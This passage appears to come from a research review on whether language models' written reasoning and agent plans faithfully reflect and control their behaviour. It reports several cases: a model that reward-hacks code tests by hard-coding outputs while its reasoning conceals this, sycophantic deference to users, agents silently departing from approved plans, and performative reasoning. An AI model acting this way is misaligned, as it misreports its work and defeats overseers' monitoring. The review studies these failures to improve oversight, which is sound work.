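This is weaker than their condition for faithful reasoning, p(a | q, r) = p(a | r), because the hidden states h depend on the question as well as on the words of the reasoning. For example, the reasoning might give only the method for the pencil sum, without the numbers. The model attended to the 3, 12 and 10 while writing it, so the hidden states may contain those numbers, or even the answer, 26. The masked model could then answer correctly even though the written reasoning is not sufficient.

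Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information can pass this way and count it as having gone through the reasoning. That is accurate as a description of the model's attention connections, but it doesn't help an overseer who can only read and edit the reasoning text.

Other experiments show that such information can be substantial. DeLise and Cromelin gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, and kept only the hidden states for the latest 512 tokens. Just after the code left that window, they asked each model to pick it from four candidates. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the CASE experiments, was right 82% of the time. The other four ranged from 32% to 100%. When the models processed the last 512 tokens from scratch, they did about as well as chance (25%).

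Llama lost the code fairly quickly. In a version with a longer introduction to the code, its accuracy fell from 79% to 56% over the next eight tokens. Distance offers less protection in CASE because the answer can attend to every reasoning token, including those right after the question.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model relies on the information that hidden states carry from masked text. Its models reason in blocks, summarize each block, and then continue with the block masked and the summary visible. CASE is similar, but it masks the question instead of a block of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 66.1% in normal use. It scored 50.8% when the researchers kept the text of the summaries but recomputed the summaries' hidden states without the blocks. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, since the model had trained with the original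 states.

They also inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a small network to read it from the hidden states at the block's summary. Although the summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode, the network got 65% of the digits right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for a 32-billion one, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 27% and 23% even at the next summary, which couldn't attend to the block at all. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports a smaller unintended leak of the same kind, in which a model reusing the stored hidden states for a passage could sometimes repeat a name that had come before the passage.

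### Where the mask is partial

CASE hides only part of the question. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible so that the model can match its reasoning to one of them. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question's tokens so that the proposition the model has to judge stays visible.

On that dataset, CASE made the direct effect worse for two of the three models, raising it from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen. Llama's combined score still rose from 0.543 to 0.723 because its filler and early-answering scores improved so much.

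Hiding more of the question made the problem worse, even though the visible proposition seems an obvious cause. With the trained Llama model, the direct effect was 0.226 with no mask, 0.480 with 80% of the question masked, and 0.650 with all of it masked. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that sees too little of the question struggles to keep to the right decision when they alter something.

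Randomness in the model's answers can't by itself explain a figure of 0.650. If the answer depended only on the reasoning text, and the model answered "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, two separate answers would differ with probability 2p(1 - p), which is never more than one half. Unless many of the answers were neither yes nor no, the altered question must still have influenced the answer. Since every question token was masked, that influence probably came through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens.

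This would make sense for StrategyQA. The reasoning "An apple is less dense than water, so it floats" supports "no" if the question is whether an apple would sink and "yes" if the question is whether it would float. The text doesn't determine the answer unless it repeats the question, so a model that can't attend to the question has to infer the question from the hidden states. On the science questions, the reasoning more often points to one of the visible options, which may be why the direct effect there was close to zero.

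### Masking compared with deletion

Deleting the question and having the model reread its reasoning would close this route. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama, keeping the CASE training and replacing only the mask. These were the results on ARC-Easy:

| | Accuracy (%) | Filler | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 94.4 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |
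| Deletion | 93.8 | 0.374 | 0.066 | 0.994 | 0.202 | 0.374 |

On ARC-Challenge, masking also had higher accuracy than deletion (86.8% against 85.6%) and a higher combined score (0.650 against 0.444). The researchers attribute this to the hidden states. Masking removes only the direct path from the question to the answer, whereas deletion also means that the text's hidden states are computed without the question.

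This is a reasonable explanation for the small difference in accuracy, since the masked model has more information to answer from, but it is a poor reason to call the mask more faithful. The direct effect penalises leaked information if altering the question changes the answer, which almost never happened with the mask on ARC-Easy. But a leak that only strengthens the answer the reasoning already favours need not lower any of the four scores. The early-answering score may even penalise deletion because it works well. The empty-question set trained the model on exactly the input it gets after deletion, and a model that is good at answering from the reasoning alone may need less of it. The model never trained with the mask, so its answers may change more often just because it handles shortened reasoning less well.

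The direct effect of 0.202 for deletion is also suspicious. With the question deleted, the answer stage receives the same reasoning whether or not the question was altered, so only chance variation should change the answer. But a model that is right 93.8% of the time on the same input can give two different answers on at most 12.4% of questions, so something other than the reasoning must have changed. It may have been the answer options, but the paper doesn't explain. Until someone repeats the comparison with only the reasoning carried over, the lower combined score is weak evidence against deletion. The accuracy figures are more reliable, and they show that deletion lowered accuracy by about one point.

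### The same mask during training

Jia and colleagues instead apply the mask only when reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, blocking attention from the answer to the question. The model can still see the question when it writes its reasoning and answer. The mask therefore doesn't guarantee that answers will depend on the reasoning after training, so its value depends on what the model learns.

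In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model earned rewards for repairing programs so that they passed a set of visible tests. It learned to cheat by writing the expected outputs into the program. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its reasoning almost never showed this and described a normal repair instead. After training with the mask, the list of expected outputs appeared in the reasoning much more often. The model still cheated, and with every training method the programs passed only about 32% of a hidden set of tests. This is still an improvement because a monitor reading the reasoning could now catch the cheating.

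Masking during training doesn't work with the standard software for fast attention, and the extra memory and computation it needs grow with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues found it impractical for a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 10,000 tokens per problem. For that model, they used a less computationally demanding method that leaves attention unchanged but lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. The model did as well on mathematics as one with ordinary training, and followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time, while with ordinary training that share fell as training went on.

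## Counterfactual Simulation Training: rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

As the thyroid cases showed, an answer can depend on the written reasoning and still be influenced by something the reasoning never mentions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, address this with CST, which rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had proposed this property, counterfactual simulatability, as a way to evaluate explanations: a person who reads a good explanation should be able to infer correctly what the model would do with other inputs. The CST reward does not require the model to use its reasoning when it answers.

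### The training loop

1. A program or a language model makes a pair of related questions. In a cue-based pair, the first question contains a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion or a comment marking one option as correct, and the changed question omits it. In a general variation, a language model alters the question more freely, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance.
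2. The model answers the two questions separately, writing reasoning each time.
3. The simulator reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the changed question. The reasoning passes if the prediction matches the model's actual answer.
4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, making up to ten attempts to get it past the simulator.
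5. Training makes the passing reasoning more likely and the failing reasoning less likely. The whole loop runs for up to six rounds.

Write r+ and a+ for passing reasoning and its answer, and r- and a- for a failing pair. The loss is

-R ln p(r+, a+ | q) - 0.4 R ln(1 - p(r-, a- | q)).

The weight R is 5 when reading the reasoning changes whether the simulator's prediction is correct. To find these cases, a second simulator makes the same prediction from the question and answer alone.

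That comparison matters because a simulator can predict well without using the text. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on samples where the classifier was wrong half the time. On several datasets, a simulator that saw only the task description and category names predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time. Adding explanations changed its predictions little, because it could mostly solve the task without them. Hase and Potts also guard against this problem by keeping only general variations on which the model and the simulator would give different answers.

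### A user's suggested answer

In one example, a woman eats the last donut after her husband said he was saving it for the morning. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds, "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?" GPT-OSS-120B answers "no", but it answers "yes" without the added sentence.

Before training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter, perhaps rude but not unacceptable. A simulator reading this would wrongly expect "no" to the changed question too. After training, the model wrote that ignoring the husband's wishes was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answered "no", but the simulator could now predict the "yes" to the changed question.

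CST penalises reasoning that conceals the model giving in to the user, but not the giving in itself. It also penalises reasoning that credits the user's opinion when the model would have answered "no" anyway, because that reasoning would lead the simulator to the wrong prediction.

Tests that edit the reasoning could miss the problem in the original donut answer. If replacing "minor" with "serious" in the reasoning changed the answer to "yes", the answer would pass as dependent on the reasoning, even though the user's sentence had determined what the model wrote there. Changing the question exposes the influence of the user's sentence.

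### Results with planted cues

When the cue is the only difference between the questions, the simulator acts as a monitor that has to detect whether the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts score it by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it detects and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly doesn't flag. A monitor that detects a quarter of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms scores √(0.25 × 1), or 50%.

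For GPT-OSS-120B, this score rose by 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets covering logical entailment, ethics and law. The 35 points are a gain in this combined score, although the abstract calls them accuracy. The simulator without access to the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text. On the entailment questions (SNLI), the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. These rates imply a gain of at least 57 points, more than the paper reports for any dataset, so they may come from a different run.

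The table gives monitor scores in percent for models trained on MMLU questions. "New" cues are kinds that the model never saw in training.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, new cues | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, new cues | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ARC (school science) | 55 | 90 |
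| GPT-OSS-20B | ETHICS (everyday moral questions) | 36 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MedQA (medical exams) | 25 | 72 |

The method transfers well to new subjects and new cues, and the largest model gained more than the smallest. It clearly fails on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained a model directly on four of these cues, it learned the training examples perfectly but barely improved on new questions with the same cues. They suspect that language models handle negation badly. The result is still surprising, because every question had only two options, so evidence against one also pointed to the other.

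Instructions raised scores much less than training did. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. Giving GPT-OSS-120B more room to reason made almost no difference.

Much of the method's efficiency comes from rewriting the reasoning. With rewriting, GPT-OSS-120B reached a score of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning without rewriting, which sampled eight pieces of reasoning per question, took more than ten hours to reach the same score. It also did worse on new cues (67% against 81%) and lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length about the same.

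Accuracy on the underlying questions usually fell by one or two points. Training never rewarded correct answers, and Hase and Potts expect that adding such a reward would recover the loss. In one run on science questions, accuracy stayed at 98.5%, and it fell only from 90.2% to 90.1% on a separate, harder set.

### Why general variations are harder

On general variations, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and not all of that came from better reasoning. On the entailment questions and one of the two ethics sets, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0 respectively. On the other ethics set and the law questions, the simulator also improved when it couldn't see the reasoning, which means the model's answers had become more predictable. There was no gain on MMLU.

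In one successful example, a parent claims to have stopped taking a son camping because he knows how to swim, and the model has to judge whether the reason is justifiable. The model answers "no", and it also answers "no" when the reason is changed to the son not being able to swim. Before training, the simulator failed to predict the second answer from the model's reasoning about the first. After training, that reasoning mentioned that a child doesn't need to be able to swim to go camping, and the simulator predicted the second answer correctly.

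Nothing in the model's input indicated that the changed question would be about a child who can't swim. Another experiment suggests that this is a large part of the difficulty. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the first question to the changed one, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. It learned to talk about cues but had to guess which one would appear, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. In the usual setup, the planted cue is in the first question, so the model already has the cue it needs to explain in its input.

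Models' explanations can help predict their behaviour even without counterfactual simulation training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about the models' behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. When models did receive the training, those trained on cue-based pairs did not improve on general variations, and those trained on general variations did not improve on cue-based pairs. A developer who wants reasoning that explains behaviour broadly would probably need to train on many kinds of changed question.

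Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, interpreted the contrast between 35 points and 2 as a sign that planted cues overstate general performance. They looked for influences that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's outputs in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". They used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour.

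This training carried over to planted opinions, which it had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its moral verdict. Afterwards, the model gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak simulators, but their specific, confident predictions were often wrong and misled strong simulators.

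### Predicting an answer without using the text

A model can earn CST's full reward with reasoning that plays no part in its answer. In the donut case, it might settle on "no" as soon as it reads the user's opinion, then accurately write that it deferred to the user. Deleting that explanation would not change the answer. Hase and Potts report no truncation or corruption tests, so their results don't show whether CST makes answers depend on the text more, less, or about the same.

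The rewriting method gives some reason for doubt. The rewriter is given the cue and the model's answer without it. If the cue influenced the answer, the rewriter is instructed to argue strongly for the answer given without the cue, then announce a change of mind because of the cue. The donut reasoning follows this pattern closely. The rewriter composes this explanation with both answers available, so the steps in it need not resemble how the model reached either one. The model has no rewriter at test time, so it has to learn for itself when the pattern applies. The low rate of false alarms on the entailment questions is good evidence that it did.

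Accurate prediction also does not show that a model is reporting on its own internal processes. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so knowing how a model tends to behave was apparently enough for accurate prediction.

The reward can also affect behaviour. Reasoning mostly corrects the simulator when a cue has changed the answer, so giving those cases extra weight encourages the model both to mention the cue and to follow it. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models. Higher weights could make the models follow cues more, while lower weights could sometimes both improve monitoring and reduce the influence of cues. Because CST scores the text itself, it could also reward text that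 merely helps the simulator predict correctly.

### Training for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat objectives like this as one case of a more general kind of training. They argue that developers usually judge each output separately, although some failures appear only when one compares outputs. "Yes" and "no" are both defensible answers to the donut question, but the fault is that the model switches between them depending on the user's opinion.

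Their proposal is to add a consistency function φ to the ordinary training objective, which gives

ordinary objective + λ E[φ(q1, a1, q2, a2)],

where q1 and q2 are related questions, a1 and a2 are the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For sycophancy, φ is 0 if the answer stays the same when only the user's opinion changes, and -1 if it doesn't. For written reasoning, φ is 0 if the reasoning explains the difference between the two cases, and -1 otherwise. The first version would train the model to give the same verdict on the donut whatever the user thinks. The second, like CST, would accept the switch as long as the reasoning accounts for it.

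The case for this approach is mostly practical. Checking whether two answers agree is often easier than specifying the right answer, and a language model can do much of the checking, so developers could reuse the same training methods for many faults. However, someone still has to decide which questions are related and what counts as agreement. Pres, Li and colleagues accept this, but consider it easier than specifying the right answers.

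The paper contains no experiments, but an overlapping group tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). They had the model state its rules for handling sensitive requests and rewarded rules that matched its behaviour. Another model then read the rules and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse or accept under those rules. Llama refused 92% of the requests it should have refused, up from 36%, and still accepted 99% of the others. Its MMLU score stayed within about two points.

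They also ran the training in reverse, changing the behaviour to fit the rules. The success rate of attempts to elicit harmful responses fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. This is encouraging for the general approach, but it is only indirect evidence about written reasoning, because the rules described policy and were not steps towards an answer.

Models can also easily be consistent in useless ways. Without safeguards, the models in *Self-CTRL* tended to claim that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict and predicts very little. A model that says it will refuse every request, and then does, is also consistent. The researchers added a penalty for unnecessary refusals and asked for rules that specified what the model would and wouldn't do.

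Bad behaviour can also be consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training suppressed some of the faults that researchers had deliberately given models, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but made sycophancy worse. The paper recommends correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. The same precaution seems sensible for CST, which fully rewards a model that always defers to the user and always says so.

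## Agents that write a plan before they act

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads a task and chooses an action, such as opening a file or clicking a link. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, and the model chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches its step limit. Many agents write a plan at the start or get one in the developer's instructions.

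In most agents the plan is just more text in the context. Write q for the task, r for the plan, and h_t for the record of actions and results before step t. The model chooses its next action from

p(a_t | q, r, h_t).

As in ordinary chain of thought, q can affect the output directly, so the agent can act without using the plan. The record h_t also grows with every step, while the plan stays the same length. An agent has to follow its plan only if something outside the model enforces it, as the interpreter does in CaMeL.

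### Plans that come with the instructions

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 attempts to fix bugs in real software. They used four language models with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search, edit and run code. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers compared this plan with seven variations. In each, they made one change. They removed the plan, left out reproduction, left out validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a closing summary, moved the patch before reproduction, or repeated the plan every five steps.

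The compliance score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of planned phases that appear, the share that first appear in the right order, and a score that falls when the agent adds unplanned phases. An agent that writes its test before looking at the code, but otherwise keeps to the plan, gets 1, 0.75 and 1, or 0.91 overall. The scores reported here are from runs with reminders every five steps, on the main set of 497 bugs. Reminders raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the other models' about the same.

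| Model | Phases covered | In order | No extra phases | Overall, bug fixed | Overall, bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The first three score columns are for attempts that fixed the bug. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost points for extra phases mainly because they also ran the project's existing tests, which is good practice. On a harder set of bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average across all the plans.

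A model can comply closely with a plan without the plan causing its actions. Devstral-small went through mostly the same phases without a plan and fixed only slightly fewer bugs, so it had probably learned the routine in training. The two DeepSeek models complied less, but removing the plan reduced the number of bugs they fixed by more. Without it, they mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it.

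The altered plans are better evidence, because they work like counterfactual edits. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The omission evidently stopped them from writing tests they would have written unprompted, and they fixed notably fewer bugs than with no plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Agents that ignored their plans would have done equally well in both cases, so the plans must have affected what these agents did.

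The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker, although its success fell the most. When the plan left out reproduction, the model issued badly formed commands in 349 attempts, which caused repeated errors and ended the attempts early. The same thing happened in 413 attempts when the only change was a request for a summary at the end. Its performance seems to have been sensitive to any change in the instructions, so we can infer little from its failures about whether it was following a bad plan.

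The models also did not follow some changes to the plan. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first, and its order score on fixed bugs was 0.75.

### How quickly a plan's effect fades

The plans in that study came from developers. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how plans that agents write themselves affect the model's hidden states. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Before the agent's second action, they prompted it to list each step it would take.

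The researchers then replayed the same actions and results twice, once with the request and plan in the history and once without. Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states in the two replays by cosine distance. Cosine distance is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the average distance over 80 tasks was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages over 20 tasks were 0.382 and 0.068. Before the plan, the distance was practically zero, as expected, because the histories were identical until then.

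The obvious reading is that the model stops using the plan almost at once, but Mehta and Datta list several reasons for caution:

- The history with the plan is longer, which shifts the position of everything after it.
- It contains an extra exchange between user and model, which could change the hidden states whatever the plan said.
- From the second action on, the history without the plan includes the thoughts the agent wrote while it could see the plan.

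The last of these could explain much of the decline. If the agent writes "I have the mug, so next I go to the sink", both histories contain that part of the plan, and the distance would then shrink even if the plan still determined every action. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, Mehta and Datta suggest replacing the plan with filler of the same length or with a shuffled plan, but they did not run these controls. In a small test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the distance instead grew over the run to about 0.13.

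A difference in hidden states also doesn't necessarily change the action. The researchers discarded the actions the model proposed in the replay without the plan, so they don't know how often it would have acted differently. In 31 runs where a judge model found that the agent had departed from its plan, the distance usually dropped below 0.05 before the departure, about four steps earlier on average. But the distance shrinks early in most Llama runs, so this order is weak evidence that the agent departed from its plan because the plan's effect on its hidden states had faded.

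### Whether agents carry out the plans they announce

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, examined the actions themselves. They had three models choose one of four kinds of plan and write one for each task:

- Predefined: a fixed list of steps.
- Sequential: a list that the agent may revise after each step.
- Hierarchical: goals divided into smaller goals.
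- Search: several competing plans, from which the agent keeps the best result.

In the first test, an ordinary agent had the plan in its context and passed if its actions matched every step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Agents passed in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, 12–25% on software repair, 28–45% on Mind2Web (tasks on websites) and 42–68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. They also kept to hierarchical plans less often than sequential ones, though the hierarchical plans were usually longer.

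Some of this decline is expected because longer plans have more steps that can be missed. If an agent carries out each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it will complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The check also counts sensible departures from the plan as failures. In one run, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa and then look for a second pillow, but the agent found both on the same armchair and did not need the second search. People also found the runs hard to judge, with two annotators agreeing on only 71% of 100 runs. After correcting for chance, the automatic check agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other.

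The researchers then built a separate executor for each kind of plan. For example, the executor for a predefined plan is a program that gives the model one step at a time, in the written order. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models solved.

| Task set and model | No plan | Plan in context | Executor for the kind the model chose | Best single kind for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
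| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
| Software repair, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| Software repair, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 57.7 (search) |

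The rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld highlighted in the abstract comes from using search on every task. Search tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt. More attempts explain only a small part of the gain, since three ordinary runs with the same judge reached 52.6%. When the model chose which kind of plan to use, the gain was 24 points instead of 44. The models did no better than they would have if their choices had been shuffled among the tasks.

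Oota and colleagues describe their executors as preserving the plan's structure by design, but the program guarantees only the order in which it hands out the steps. The instructions for several executors call the step a "HINT" and tell the model to ignore it if the original task requires something else. On software repair, DeepSeek-V4's predefined executor completed an average of 1.4 of 4.8 steps and finished the whole plan 1% of the time. The executors clearly helped the agents solve tasks, but the results don't show that the agents' actions depended more on the content of the plans.

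### Reminders, training and separate executors

Repeating the plan is the easiest way to strengthen its influence. In the software study, reminders every five steps improved success for all four models, and Liu and colleagues observed that they stopped agents from drifting into irrelevant directories. Mehta and Datta found no such benefit on 30 household tasks, where the number of tasks solved with and without repeated plans differed by at most one. Reminders may help more in software tasks because the agent's history grows long and cluttered with code and error messages. The software plan was also a well-tested routine, while the household agents were reminded of plans they had written themselves.

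But a plan can't replace the rest of the history. In another test, Mehta and Datta deleted everything except the instructions and the last four messages, as developers sometimes do to save space. Success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. It was 20.7% when they also kept the plan, and 24.7% when they added reminders at moments chosen by a small predictor. An agent that has lost the record of its actions probably can't tell which steps of the plan it has already done.

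A second option, which Liu and colleagues recommend, is to train models to follow whatever plan they are given instead of a particular routine. Developers could adapt FRODO to train on two different plans for the same task, each with its own correct actions, but none of the three studies tried this. *CoDA* (2025) argues that separately designed planners and executors often fit together badly and that the executor may fail to follow the plan. This is a reason to train them together, although joint training could also let them develop a private code.

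The third option is to separate the planner from the executor and limit what the executor can read. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for websites with two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the plan and the code of the current web page, and turns the next step into a click or some typing. After each action, it discards redundant code from the page.

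These are the percentages of 165 WebArena-Lite tasks that the system completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained, one plan per task | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Trained, new plan after each action | 44.2 | 53.9 |

With the trained executor, plans from an untrained planner led to worse results than no plan, much as in the software study. Erdogan and colleagues explain that the untrained planner didn't know the websites, so its plans confused the executor. The comparison isn't exact, because the executor in the top row was trained to work without plans. But the same trained executor did much better with better plans, so it probably wasn't ignoring them. Nobody edited individual steps to see whether the matching actions changed, so we don't know how strongly the actions depend on the plan.

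Other systems restrict the executor further. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each executor receives the planner's instructions for one subtask and the outputs of the subtasks it builds on, but never the overall task. This is a text bottleneck for agents. Write r_t for the current instructions and o_t for the results the executor can read. It then chooses from

p(a_t | r_t, o_t).

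If an overseer deletes a step that emails a file to someone, no executor is told to send it. In Oota and colleagues' system, deleting the step might not prevent the email, because an executor that can see the original task may decide that the email is required. The bottleneck is still incomplete, since an executor might guess the task from an earlier output. It also doesn't ensure that the executor follows its instructions correctly.

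### When the plan is wrong

An agent that can only follow its plan will also follow a bad plan. Liu and colleagues found 11 to 34 bugs per model that the agent fixed without a plan but not with the standard one. Most of these were due to chance variation between runs, and 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers accounted for it. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor how closely agents follow their plans, but not to maximise it.

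An agent can avoid some of these failures by silently departing from its plan, as Devstral-small did when it wrote its test early. But an overseer who approved the plan then no longer knows what the agent will do. If the agent must write a new plan before changing course, it can still adapt, and the overseer can read the change before it takes effect.

In Erdogan and colleagues' system, the planner writes a new plan after every action the executor takes, using the current page and the earlier plans and actions. Once the executor has opened the Contributors page, for instance, the new plan can name the person to follow. Success rose from 43.6% to 53.9% with replanning, although the planner also had extra training for it, which may account for part of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that replanning so often is slow. It also makes oversight harder, because a task with eight actions produces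 about eight plans to read. Each plan guides only one action before the next replaces it, so a reviewer who approves its later steps has little assurance that the agent will follow them.

Two other designs need fewer revisions. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) divides the task into subtasks and lets the agent revise only the plan for the current one, so an overseer has less new text to check. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) instructs its planner to write in advance what the executor should do if a step succeeds and if it fails. The executor then has no decisions to make, but the plan covers only failures that the planner foresees.

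Replanning doesn't always help. Oota and colleagues ran every task with both the predefined executor, which never changes its list of steps, and the sequential executor, which can. The sequential executor did better in 7 of 12 pairings of model and task set. On ALFWorld it did better with all three models, by 4 to 11 points, which makes sense because the agent doesn't know where objects are until it looks. On software repair it did worse with two of the three models, by 6 and 8 points. The predefined executor could ignore a step that didn't fit, so it could adapt somewhat without writing the change down. The comparison may therefore understate how much an agent would lose if it had to follow its original plan exactly.

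When an agent can learn everything relevant before it starts, committing to a full plan may work better than acting step by step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested models on 50 planning puzzles, with a program checking every action. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable puzzles when the model had to write the whole plan in advance. When models acted step by step, the best result was 40%, even though they could have requested the same description, written a full plan and carried it out. Most failures came from attempting an impossible action, and the agents seldom checked the current state before acting.

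Ten of the puzzles had no solution, and the models identified them as unsolvable less than 10% of the time. Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan, which would save a lot of computation. But an agent that rarely detects an impossible goal may also be slow to detect that its plan has failed.

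## Why text that an answer depends on may still not give the real reason

Most of the methods covered so far aim to make the answer causally depend on the written reasoning. That is enough for an overseer who wants to steer a model by editing its reasoning. But someone who reads the reasoning to learn why the model gave an answer also needs it to be faithful, which causal dependence doesn't ensure.

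Suppose a model works out that 26 pencils are left before it writes anything, then writes "3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26" because its training rewarded tidy solutions. A second stage reads only those lines and answers 26. Editing the lines to give another number changes the answer, but the lines don't describe how the model got 26. The answer can also depend on a single phrase that states it, or on a private meaning that the writer and the reader of the text learned together in training.

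### Answers the model reaches before writing

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, arrive at their final answer. They used a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each piece of reasoning, they tried to predict the option the model would eventually choose, in three ways:

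- Early answer: they ran a truncation test at that point.
- Probe: they trained a small network to predict the final answer from the model's hidden states up to that point.
- Monitor: another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it had indicated, or replied "N/A" if there was none.

If the early answer and the probe are right long before the monitor is, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They measured it as the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rises during the reasoning and how fast the accuracy of the early answer or the probe does. A score near zero means they rise at about the same rate.

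| Model and comparison | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, early answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, early answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

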